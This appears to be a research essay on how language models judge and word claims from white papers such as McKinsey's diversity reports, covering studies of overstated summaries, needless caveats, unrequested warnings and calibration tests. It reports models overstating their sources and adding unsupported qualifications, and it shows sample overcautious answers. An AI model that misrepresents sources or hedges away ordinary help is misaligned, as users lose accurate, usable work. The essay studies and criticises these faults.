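This is weak evidence that models ignore conflicts of interest, because the disclosures were very indirect. In the customer thread, the analyst adds "Same model I built when I sourced them", which hints at a personal stake in the deal. In the public health thread, the analyst mentions presenting the model at a conference, which sounds more like a qualification. The average also doesn't separate the analyst's conflicts from those of the other sources, even though relying more on the analyst is sensible if the bank has a conflict.

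A clear statement such as "the firm that wrote this report sells advice on the subject" might have a larger effect. People find research less credible when they learn it was privately funded, according to a study cited in *Under the Influence* (2026). There seems to be no published test of whether industry funding affects models' judgements in the same way. Even if it does, whether a model responded well would depend on how much the publisher should count in that case.

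### Quality scores from a title and abstract

If models judged research by its methods, their scores should be more accurate when they can read the methods. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, using 58 journal articles from one department at the University of Sheffield. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash to score each article 30 times from the full text and 30 times from the title and abstract, then compared the average scores with the department's confidential ratings.

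The scores correlated moderately with the experts' ratings whether or not the models had the full text, though they were lowest when the models saw only the title and abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models were guessing the quality of the articles rather than evaluating them. The sample of 58 articles is too small to rule out some benefit from the full text.

The written reviews also suggest that the models were guessing. One GPT-4o review based on an abstract included a request for more detail about the sample and data coding, which the full article already provided. Gemini gave a score of 3 out of 4 in 95% of its reviews of the PDFs. A high score from a model is therefore poor evidence that a report's method is sound, because the model might have produced much the same ranking from the summary. The researchers excluded the department's grey literature because it was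 much longer and written for practitioners, so it is unclear whether the result applies to white papers.

### Evidence from newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. Two studies from late 2026 suggest that some of the problems remain.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol real experimental results and asked how likely a related biological hypothesis was to be true. Both models ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four. But their probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time, mainly because they were too low. The researchers trained a smaller open model to give accurate probabilities, and it outperformed both. Developers can therefore use training to improve how models weigh evidence.

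Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found a gap between what a model can work out and what it tells the user. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 new research questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps. In a related test, three models overstated how closely a cited paper matched the user's question in 138 cases, and rejected 120 of those claims when they checked the papers separately. The study is about novelty rather than statistics, but the models again did better when they checked one source at a time.

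### What this suggests about a consultancy report

None of these experiments used a consultancy report, so any conclusion about one is an inference. McKinsey's 2023 edition has four features that each increased a source's influence in at least one experiment: a famous name, a described method, precise percentages, and claims that many articles repeat in their own words. Its figures also differ greatly from the academic averages, and in Pradhan and Goley's threads, good presentation increased a source's influence most when the source disagreed with all the others. A model that combines McKinsey's 39% with several academic papers will probably give McKinsey's figure too much weight.

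There are good reasons to doubt how far this inference goes. In the threads, only the analyst described a method, but academic papers also describe theirs. McKinsey's percentages are possible, so its weaknesses differ in kind from the errors in the threads. Models may also remember published criticism of McKinsey, which they couldn't do for an invented source. Both main experiments asked for a single choice or number, while an ordinary answer can explain why sources disagree.

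The safest approach is to have the model check the report separately before combining it with other sources. Specific questions, such as "Did McKinsey measure diversity before or after profits?", are more useful than a general request to find problems, because the models in Pradhan and Goley's reviews found fault with every valid claim.

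## Wording the answer: qualifications, warnings and their costs

A model that has checked a report carefully can still mislead the user when it words the answer. It can overstate the finding by leaving out the limits it found, or add so many qualifications that the user misses the finding. Models have made both mistakes in recent experiments, and an instruction meant to prevent one can cause the other.

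### Summaries that claim too much

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it had any of these features:

- It described a whole category without giving a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
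- It reported a past result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

For 100 medical articles, the researchers also compared the models' summaries with ones experts had written for other doctors. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70) relative to the experts' summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised.

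The phrase "nearly five times more likely" in the paper's abstract is easy to misread, because the figure of 4.85 compares odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of the expert summaries had a generalised conclusion, their odds would be 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying that by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08 for the models, which corresponds to a chance of about 68%. The models would then be a little over twice as likely as the experts to generalise.

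In one example, researchers had found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 summarized this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, omitting the dose, the comparison and the 26 weeks. A summary of a McKinsey report can lose the same kind of detail by shortening "large listed companies in the top quartile" to "diverse companies".

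Peters and Chin-Yee's standard is strict, because a change of tense is enough for a claim to count as broader. They didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified. Summaries by the three Claude models they tested did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how broad their claims were. Developers have since replaced all ten models in the study.

Instructing the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made most of them more likely to generalise, and roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Such conclusions appeared in 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of medical abstracts after a simple request and in 80% after the accuracy prompt, compared with 20% of the abstracts themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 31% to 24%.

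### How SmoothScore measures overstatement

A consultancy's claim is more likely to reach users through a research report that draws on many documents. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested this harder task on newer systems. They use "smoothing" for a conclusion that has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than those documents allow. Their method, SmoothScore, has five steps:

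1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, keeping any limits the report attached to them.
2. One agent searches every cited document for evidence that supports a conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. A model lists the separate aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as performance or cost.
4. It sorts the evidence by aspect, so that findings on the same point are side by side.
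5. A judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means it is materially overstated.

In one case, a system concluded that one method of generating images was more promising than another. A paper it cited reported that people preferred the first method's images in comparisons, but that the method scored lower on a standard benchmark. The conclusion would have passed a check for whether any cited page supported it.

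Singha Roy and colleagues ran seven systems on four sets of research questions. The table gives the lowest and highest share of overstated conclusions across the four sets:

| System | Materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
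| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

The judge found at least 22% of every system's conclusions materially overstated on every set. The exact percentages are uncertain, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of those verdicts. Two human annotators also gave the same score to only 58% of conclusions, so part of the disagreement comes from the task itself.

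SmoothScore compares a conclusion only with the documents the report cites. A report that cited only McKinsey and repeated its figures faithfully could get a perfect score, even though it left out all the academic research. A low (good) score therefore shows that a system described its sources fairly, but doesn't measure how well it chose them.

The researchers noticed more smoothing when a question asked which of two options was better, because that wording implies that one of them is. "Does diversity pay?" may have a similar effect, since it is a yes-or-no question.

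### Reading the documents before summarising them

Many of these systems read little of the sources they cite. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, about as long as a short paragraph. Such an extract is unlikely to include a warning on page 6 of a white paper.

Singha Roy and colleagues had both models write the reports again with the full text of the cited documents, with instructions to match each claim to the evidence, or with both. The table gives the share of conclusions that were still materially overstated:

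| Version | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Instructions and full documents | 12% | 25% |

Instructions can't restore a limitation that is missing from the model's input, and a model given the full text may still leave the limitation out. Combining instructions with the full text removed more than half of the overstatement, but the resulting reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long.

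The rewritten conclusions were often more accurate without sounding less certain. In a report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, Sonnet 5 or Luna first ruled out permanently freezing the important parts of a network, although some of the cited papers had done this successfully. The revised conclusion listed freezing as one option among several, which accounted for the papers' findings without adding "may" or "perhaps".

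### Caveats that nothing supports

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite mistake in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers published before ChatGPT's release and asked 12 models to revise each one to hold up under peer review. The models received only the paragraph and a sentence about where it came from.

Another model then looked for ungrounded qualifications, meaning caveats that nothing in the original paragraph supports. These included statements that the results fail to show something, doubts the authors had not raised, and vague limits such as "in the evaluated settings". The main measure is:

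rate = 100 × sentences with an ungrounded qualification ÷ total words

Two such sentences in a 150-word paragraph give a rate of 1.33. The table shows the rates for paragraphs that analyse or interpret results. It also shows how the models treated the authors' claims in all 77 paragraphs. A softened claim is weaker or narrower than the original, and a retracted one is explicitly denied.

| Writer | Rate, analysis | Rate, discussion | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
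|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | 0.00 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.00 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.55 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 1.32 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.04 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 17% | 1.0% |

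GPT-6 Astra added by far the most, while the Claude and DeepSeek models added almost none. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which may behave differently.

Three models appear in both studies. GPT-5.6 Sol overstated far fewer conclusions than either Claude model in the SmoothScore tests, but it added more ungrounded qualifications than either when it revised paragraphs. This could mean that training a model to avoid one mistake makes the other more common, but three models on two different tasks are too few to establish that.

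The number of ungrounded qualifications that models added depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model added more than the authors had. Models added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns, even those that otherwise added few. When asked for scientific accuracy, with no mention of reviewers, GPT-6 Astra still added about 80% as many as it did when asked to address a reviewer's concerns. It added fewer when asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted, though still far more than when asked only to polish. A developer who wants careful answers about white papers should therefore ask for claims that match the evidence, and not tell the model to expect criticism.

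### Whether the caution was justified

Some of GPT-6 Astra's caution was justified. Two PhD students read the full papers and judged what the model had done to 58 claims when it was asked to address a reviewer's concerns. Both students classed 18 of the changes as retractions. They agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary, and none of the 18 retracted a claim that both students thought the paper supported.

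The added caveats did much worse. Of 60 ungrounded caveats, most of them written by GPT-6 Astra, both annotators judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A redundant caveat was true but gave a careful reader no new information, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

Unnecessary caution can also hide a real finding. One paper used readability scores to show that summaries from the journal eLife simplified their articles more than other summaries did. GPT-6 Astra, which had not seen the scores, wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". A model that reads only part of a consultancy report could similarly object that a check is missing when it is in the appendix.

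AI reviewers liked the extra caveats. When Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the qualifications, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. Some of that drop may reflect other content that went with them. Four PhD students who read GPT-6 Astra's revisions had the opposite reaction:

| Rating by human readers | Polished version | Version addressing reviewers' concerns |
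|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (out of 7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort needed (out of 7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| How certain the authors seem (out of 5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 100% | 100% |

Four students can't represent readers in general, and the two versions differed in more than their caveats. But the result is a good reason not to let AI graders alone decide how many caveats a model should use, because training on their scores could teach the model to add text that people find tiresome.

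### Rules for a useful qualification

A useful qualification names a specific weakness. If the same words could follow almost any study, they are probably too general. "Correlation does not imply causation" has this problem. It is more useful to say "McKinsey measured profits before it recorded who was on the executive team", which applies to very few studies and explains why the warning about correlation matters here.

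An answer needs to state a caveat only once. If it opens with the caveat, repeats it after the figure and ends by recommending caution, it makes the same point three times. Revision can also add length. When Liao and colleagues had models review and revise their own text for three rounds, the paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length.

The qualification should be in the same sentence as the claim or in the next one. People copy single sentences into slides and emails, and search tools pass on short extracts, so a caveat three paragraphs later will often be left out.

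An answer should keep a finding's numbers and scope. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, models most often broadened a finding by dropping the quantity or the group it applied to. Keeping those details, and the past tense, often removes the need for a hedge. From "In McKinsey's 2023 sample", readers can see that the result comes from one set of companies at one time.

| Draft | What is wrong with it | Better wording |
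|---|---|---|
| Diverse teams may potentially improve performance. | It hedges twice, gives no size and still suggests a cause. | Companies in McKinsey's top quartile for women executives were 39% more likely than those in the bottom quartile to have above-median profits. |
| These findings call for caution. | The reader can't tell what the problem is. | McKinsey measured profits before diversity, so the figure doesn't show that diversity raised them. |
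| The results may not apply in every context. | This is true of every study. | The sample included only large listed companies. |
| Some experts dispute this. | It doesn't identify the experts or their objection. | Two accounting professors tried the method on S&P 500 companies and found no significant gap for ethnic diversity. |

An answer doesn't need all four of the better sentences. The model should mention the weakness that would most change what the user does with the figure.

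### What readers take from "likely" and "may"

People attach very different probabilities to a word like "likely". The UN's climate panel addresses this by publishing a scale, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. A reader who hasn't seen the scale could reasonably take the word to mean 55% or 90%, and so could a reader of a model's answer, which comes with no scale.

A model that shortens McKinsey's "39% more likely to outperform" to "likely to outperform" changes the claim, because the original compares two groups, while "likely" on its own usually means a chance of more than half. If 25% of one group and 18% of another reach a target, members of the first group are 39% more likely to reach it, but 75% of them still miss it.

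Adding "may" to a claim protects readers less than writers tend to assume. Wang and Yu point out that general readers often miss the difference between "may increase" and "is linked with". Peters and Chin-Yee found that many of the overgeneralised summaries already contained words such as "may" and "suggests", which made the claims less certain but left them too broad.

The students' ratings of GPT-6 Astra's revisions show that hedges affect how confident a writer seems. That effect is appropriate when the evidence is weak, but redundant caveats make readers trust a sound finding less for no reason.

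Numbers are clearer, but a model should take them from a study, such as a reported gap, sample size or confidence interval. A statement such as "there is a 70% chance that diversity raises profits" would be the model's own estimate, and such estimates did poorly in Igoe and colleagues' tests. For its own judgement, a model should use a plain word and give the reason, as in "this is weak evidence of a cause, because McKinsey measured profits first".

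### Warnings nobody asked for

Users often supply a figure and want help with a slide, a speech or a press release, without asking whether the figure is accurate. If the model sees a problem with it, the model has to decide whether to mention it.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI released the current edition on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, and care includes doing work that people can rely on.

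These values rule out some responses to a user who asks for McKinsey's figure for a slide. A model that refuses, or substitutes another figure without saying so, is not being faithful to the request. It is not being reliable if it knows of a serious weakness in the figure and doesn't mention it, because the user may then be unable to defend the slide when questioned. Mentioning the weakness and leaving the decision to the user fits all five values.

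The values don't specify how serious a weakness has to be before the model mentions it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI also retired most of the Spec's detailed guidance on style, so more now depends on the model's judgement.

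OpenAI has tried to reduce both mistakes this year. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant that cut unnecessary caveats, and an August revision of the Spec that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A request for a slide often contains such a premise, such as the claim that McKinsey showed diversity to be profitable.

### The case against unrequested warnings

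One objection is that these warnings are paternalistic. The user may already know about the dispute and is entitled to make a one-sided case. Nobody expects a speechwriter to interrupt a draft with the other side's arguments. A model that comments on every figure also wastes the user's time, and users may stop reading the warnings.

Another objection is that the warnings can be politically selective. A model may have read far more criticism of one side's statistics than of the other's, and so question a figure that supports diversity programmes but not one that counts against them, or the reverse. The overall pattern could be unfair even if each warning were accurate. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February 2025, it stressed people's freedom to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions, and told models not to steer users with an agenda (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*,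 2025). Selective warnings would be a form of steering even if the model never stated an opinion.

Both objections are good arguments against frequent, vague or one-sided warnings, but they don't justify giving no warning at all. The audience for a slide can't see the report behind it and hasn't agreed to take the risk. The user also has a strong interest in hearing about a problem before someone in the audience points it out.

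A short, specific warning is usually worth including. Suppose 100 people ask for the same slide, and each spends five seconds reading a one-sentence note about a weakness. If only five of them didn't know about the weakness and would change the slide, the total is 500 seconds of reading, or 100 seconds per correction. A vague note takes just as long to read and probably leads to no corrections, because readers wouldn't know what to change.

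How a model should respond depends on what is wrong:

| Situation | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| The wording is false, as in "39% more profitable" | Correct it in the draft and mention the correction |
| The wording is accurate, but the evidence has a serious weakness | Write the slide and add one sentence to the user, outside the slide |
| The user already knows about the weakness | Write the slide without a warning |
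| The figure is minor or the work is informal | Usually write it without a warning |
| The user is expressing a value, as in "our leaders should reflect our customers" | Leave it alone, because no figure is involved |

If the user reads the note and decides to keep an accurate but disputed figure, the model should help and not repeat the warning.

### A direct question about boards

Suppose a user asks whether diverse boards make companies more profitable. Here are three possible answers:

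| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bad | Yes. Research shows that diverse boards drive profits, and companies with diverse leadership are 39% more likely to outperform. |
| Overcautious | The relationship between board diversity and performance is complex. Some studies suggest a possible positive association, while others do not. Correlation does not imply causation, definitions vary, and more research is needed. |
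| Good | Companies with more women on their boards have slightly higher profits on average, but the link is very weak. A 2015 review of 140 studies suggests that roughly 52 in 100 of the companies with the most women directors have above-median profits, compared with 48 in 100 of those with the fewest. This doesn't show that the women directors are the reason, since profitable companies may appoint more women. There is less research on ethnic diversity. |

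The bad answer treats a correlation as a cause and relies on a single publisher. It also uses the wrong number, because McKinsey's 39% is for executive teams.

Every statement in the overcautious answer is true, but a reader would not learn how large the link is, which kind of diversity the studies covered, or why the cause is uncertain. The same answer would fit almost any question about management if "board diversity" were replaced by "remote work" or "open-plan offices".

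The good answer has one hedge about size and one about cause, each beside the claim it limits. It gives Post and Byron's result as a number of companies in 100 because few readers could interpret a correlation of 0.047. It leaves out Norway's quota and the tests for publication bias, which would matter to someone drafting a law or reviewing the research, but most users can ask for them.

### The same slide for two figures

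Now suppose one user wants McKinsey's 39% on a slide that argues for more diverse leadership. Another wants the White House's $94 billion on a slide that argues for ending a diversity programme. A model that treats users fairly should give both the same kind of help:

| Version | McKinsey's 39% | The White House's $94 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Bad slide | Diverse companies are 39% more profitable. | DEI costs America $94 billion every year. |
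| Overcautious slide | Some research suggests a possible association between diversity and performance, but the findings are contested and may not apply in all contexts. | Some research suggests that DEI may have economic costs, but the findings are contested and may not apply in all contexts. |
| Good slide | Large companies in the top quartile for women executives were 39% more likely than those in the bottom quartile to have above-median profits (McKinsey, 2023). | White House economists estimate that DEI cost the US economy $94 billion in 2023 (Council of Economic Advisers, 2026). |
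| Good note to the user | McKinsey measured the profits before the diversity, so this figure doesn't show that diversity raised them. | The economists didn't measure DEI programmes directly. They inferred their effect from the share of minority managers in each industry. |

The overcautious slides are even-handed but useless to both users, because neither contains the figure the user asked for.

McKinsey's 39% compares two groups of companies, so the model can word it accurately on a slide without mentioning a cause. The $94 billion is an estimate of what DEI cost and can't be reworded as a correlation, so the model has to attribute it on the slide and call it an estimate. The note also matters more here. If the user wants a claim with firmer support, the model could offer the council's underlying finding that industries with more minority managers than expected had lower output per hour.

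The model also shouldn't invent a dispute about one source to match a real dispute about the other. Green and Hand tried and failed to replicate McKinsey's US result, whereas the council's critics have disputed its reasoning but haven't repeated its analysis. Writing "independent researchers have failed to replicate this" on both slides would look balanced, but it would be false on the council's slide. The model should be equally ready to raise problems with either source, describe them in equally specific terms, and put the notes in the same place.

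When testing the whole model, a developer can check this by sending both requests many times and comparing how often each gets a note. If 90% of answers add a note to McKinsey's figure and 40% add one to the White House's, the model is adding notes selectively, even if every note is accurate.

A speech needs different wording from a slide, because listeners hear each sentence only once. Many would mistake "39% more likely to have above-median profits" for "39% more profits". A speaker could instead say that McKinsey looked at more than a thousand large companies, and that those with the most women executives were more often in the more profitable half of their industry. This version leaves out the exact figure, but the audience is more likely to remember what McKinsey found.

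## Measuring whether a model weighs such evidence well

A model can word its answers well and still rely on the wrong reports. To test for this, developers need real claims, some that held up in later research and some that failed. They can then check whether the model is more confident in the ones that held up. There seems to be no such test for white papers yet. SourceBench, by Jin and colleagues, covers part of the problem by rating the quality of the pages that models cite, but it doesn't check whether the claims on those pages turned out to be right.

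### Collecting the claims

The test should use individual claims, because one report can contain both solid and weak findings. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes a useful template, a competition to build automated systems that predict whether published claims will replicate. For each claim, the teams received its wording, details of the article, and the effect size and p-value where available. White papers often leave out the p-value, so a test based on them should also include the method section.

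The claims should come from consultancies, governments, campaign groups, companies and universities, and from publishers on the left, on the right and with no clear leaning. About half the claims for each pairing of publisher type and leaning should have held up, because if most of the failed claims came from one side, a model could score well just by distrusting that side. Five types of publisher, three leanings and two outcomes make 30 combinations, so ten claims in each would require 300 in total.

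### Deciding which claims held up

Each claim needs a label for its study design, such as one-time comparison or randomised trial, and another for what later research found. The design is usually clear from the method section, but the outcome can be much harder to establish:

| Evidence about the claim | Label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large replication on new data | Held up if the result is significant and in the same direction | Even a large study can differ from the original in an important way |
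| Later studies with a stronger design | Held up or failed, if they clearly agree with the claim or rule it out | They may answer a slightly different question |
| Official correction or withdrawal | Failed, if the publisher withdrew the claim itself | Many wrong claims never get a correction |
| Expert panel | The share of experts who expect the claim to hold up | Experts are often wrong |
| None of these | Unresolved | Nobody can score the model's answer |

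In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimate that an experimental economics finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 16% chance of reflecting an effect close to zero. A successful replication the same size as the original lowers that chance to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%. The label "failed" should therefore require a replication much larger than the original, or several that agree.

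By this standard, McKinsey's 2015 US result is unresolved because Green and Hand's interval is wide enough to include a real gap. The White House's $94 billion estimate and As You Sow's findings are also unresolved, since no independent team seems to have repeated either analysis. Developers can still use all three in the parts of the test that don't need a known outcome.

The question must also match the label. If the label comes from a replication, the model should estimate the chance that the same method would give a significant result in the same direction on new data, not the chance that diversity raises profits. Matching questions to outcomes can eliminate most of the questions. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) started with 14,103 forecasting questions based on the plans for 39 studies. Only 1,459 remained after Vivalt matched them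 to published results, converted the results to a common scale and removed poor matches.

Developers should report scores under more than one definition of success. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) describes four models' forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. The models ranked in the same order under every definition of success, but their accuracy scores varied with the definition.

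### Changing one thing at a time

Matched versions of a report show what a model responds to. Each pair differs in only one respect:

| What changes | One version | Other version | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's name | A famous consultancy | An unknown firm | Little change if the data are open, a modest one if they are closed |
| Design | Researchers compare companies once | Researchers assign a recruitment method to companies at random | Much more confidence in a causal claim about the method |
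| Sample size | 200 companies | 2,000 companies | More confidence in the correlation, but little more in a cause |
| Disclosed interest | No statement | "The publisher sells advice on this subject" | Slightly less confidence, mainly where readers can't check the data |

The developer subtracts the model's confidence in one version of a report from its confidence in the other and averages the difference over many reports. If a model's average confidence in a causal claim rises by only 0.02 when the report describes a randomised trial instead of a one-time comparison, but by 0.15 when the publisher is a famous firm instead of an unknown one, the model's confidence depends much more on the publisher than on the method.

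Changing one fact in a report can require changing others. If the sample has ten times as many companies, the confidence interval should be about a third as wide. If the developer forgets to recalculate it, the report will contain inconsistent statistics like those Pradhan and Goley used on purpose. The altered reports are also fictional, so the original claim's outcome no longer applies to them. Developers can use them to learn what influences a model, but not to check whether its confidence is accurate.

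It helps to ask a model which source it would rely on, as well as for its estimate. Pradhan and Goley's Source Preference Index measures how far a model's estimate follows one source, but a precise figure might shift the estimate even if the model doesn't treat the source as credible. They also asked six models which source they would rely on most. The models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% when the analyst gave only a bare figure, so they did treat the impossible statistics as credible.

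### The Brier score and calibration error

For claims with a known outcome, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. The outcome is 1 if the claim held up and 0 if it failed:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total if the claim held up and 0.81 if it failed. A model that always assigns a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25, whatever the outcomes.

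A model gets the best expected score by stating its actual probability estimate. If a claim has a 70% chance of holding up, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 gives a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

Expected calibration error measures only whether confidence matches how often claims hold up. The developer sorts the claims into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of claims that held up:

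calibration error = sum over bins of (share of all claims in the bin × |share that held up − average confidence|)

If a bin contains a quarter of all the claims, the model's average confidence in those claims is 0.8, and 60% of them held up, the bin adds 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to the error.

### Why discernment needs its own score

Suppose 100 claims go into a test, of which 50 held up and 50 failed. The table shows four invented models, with calibration error calculated from five bins of equal width:

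| Model | Confidence in claims that held up | Confidence in claims that failed | Difference | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Trusting | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.276 | 0.225 |
| Cautious | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.241 | 0.125 |
| Discerning | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.076 | 0.275 |

The trusting model's Brier score is (0.25² + 0.70²) ÷ 2 = 0.276, which is worse than that of a model that always answers 0.5. A developer could lower all of its answers by 0.35, perhaps by telling it to be sceptical, and they would then match the cautious model's. The Brier score would improve to 0.241 and the calibration error would fall by almost half, but the model would be no better at telling good claims from bad ones. Instructions to check statistics carry this risk. In Pradhan and Goley's tests, they often lowered trust in valid evidence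 too.

Calibration error is even more misleading here, because the discerning model has the worst result and the model that always gives 0.5 has a perfect one. Every claim the discerning model rates at 0.75 holds up and every claim it rates at 0.30 fails, so its ratings are not extreme enough. The result also depends on the width of the bins. Bins narrow enough to separate 0.75 from 0.70 would raise the trusting model's error from 0.225 to 0.475. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination, their term for telling right answers from wrong ones.

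Poor calibration is often easy to correct afterwards. In the cancer trial study, 94.1% of trials counted as completed under one definition, so always giving the same high probability scored a very good 0.057. None of the four models' original forecasts beat that score. After Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts a model's stated confidence into better probabilities, all four beat it. Such rescaling doesn't change which claims a model ranks highest, so it can't improve the model's ability to tell likely claims from unlikely ones.

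Developers should therefore report discernment separately from calibration. One simple measure of discernment is the model's average confidence in claims that held up minus its average confidence in claims that failed. Another is AUROC, the chance that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen claim that held up than in a randomly chosen claim that failed. Guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

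AUROC alone would also mislead in the invented example. It is 1 for the trusting, cautious and discerning models, because each gives every claim that held up a higher number than any claim that didn't, however small the gap. Real answers vary more. If each model's answers were normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.08, AUROC would be about 0.67 for the trusting and cautious models and almost 1 for the discerning one.

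### Turning hedges into numbers

The test should score the model's wording as well as its probabilities, because users mostly see words. A developer can give the model the report and ask an ordinary question about it, then ask for a probability in a separate conversation. If both requests are in the same conversation, the model may choose its words to match the number.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three ways to convert the words:

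- a fixed table of values for phrases, based on people's ratings
- a conversion learned from a small set of examples
- a judge model that reads each phrase in context

A fixed table is the easiest for outsiders to check. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) bases its table on a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". But models use many phrases that aren't in any table. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) criticizes an earlier set of human ratings for covering only 18 expressions, and introduces a small model that scores whole sentences instead.

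People also read the same word differently, which a single value can't show. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead gives each phrase a range of values. Three models rated how confident sentences sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, ignoring whether they were true. If readers take "likely" to mean anything from 0.55 to 0.9, a claim that a model calls "likely" and that turns out false adds between 0.30 and 0.81 to the Brier total. Developers should publish that range, because the choice of table could change which model ranks first.

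A model's stated confidence may be less informative in words than in numbers. Wang and colleagues trained a model to express its confidence in several formats. On maths questions, AUROC was 0.74 when the model could say only "low", "medium" or "high", and 0.82 when it gave a probability to two decimal places.

A model's words may also fail to match its confidence. According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the meaning of phrases such as "I think" depends heavily on context, and models' hedges often don't reflect how confident they are internally. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.4 but tells the user that "research shows" it, the mismatch is worth reporting.

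Converting hedges measures only how certain an answer sounds. The developer should also record whether the answer uses causal wording, count its ungrounded qualifications, and check whether it claims more than the documents support, as Singha Roy and colleagues do with SmoothScore.

### Testing for even-handedness

A model should be equally cautious about two reports with the same design, even if their conclusions favour opposite sides. To test this, a developer can write a report that compares 1,500 listed companies at a single point in time and finds higher profits at those with more diverse managers. A second version reports lower profits at those companies, with a gap of the same size and an equally wide confidence interval. Other pairs could cover subjects such as minimum wages or school choice, so that the result doesn't depend on one dispute.

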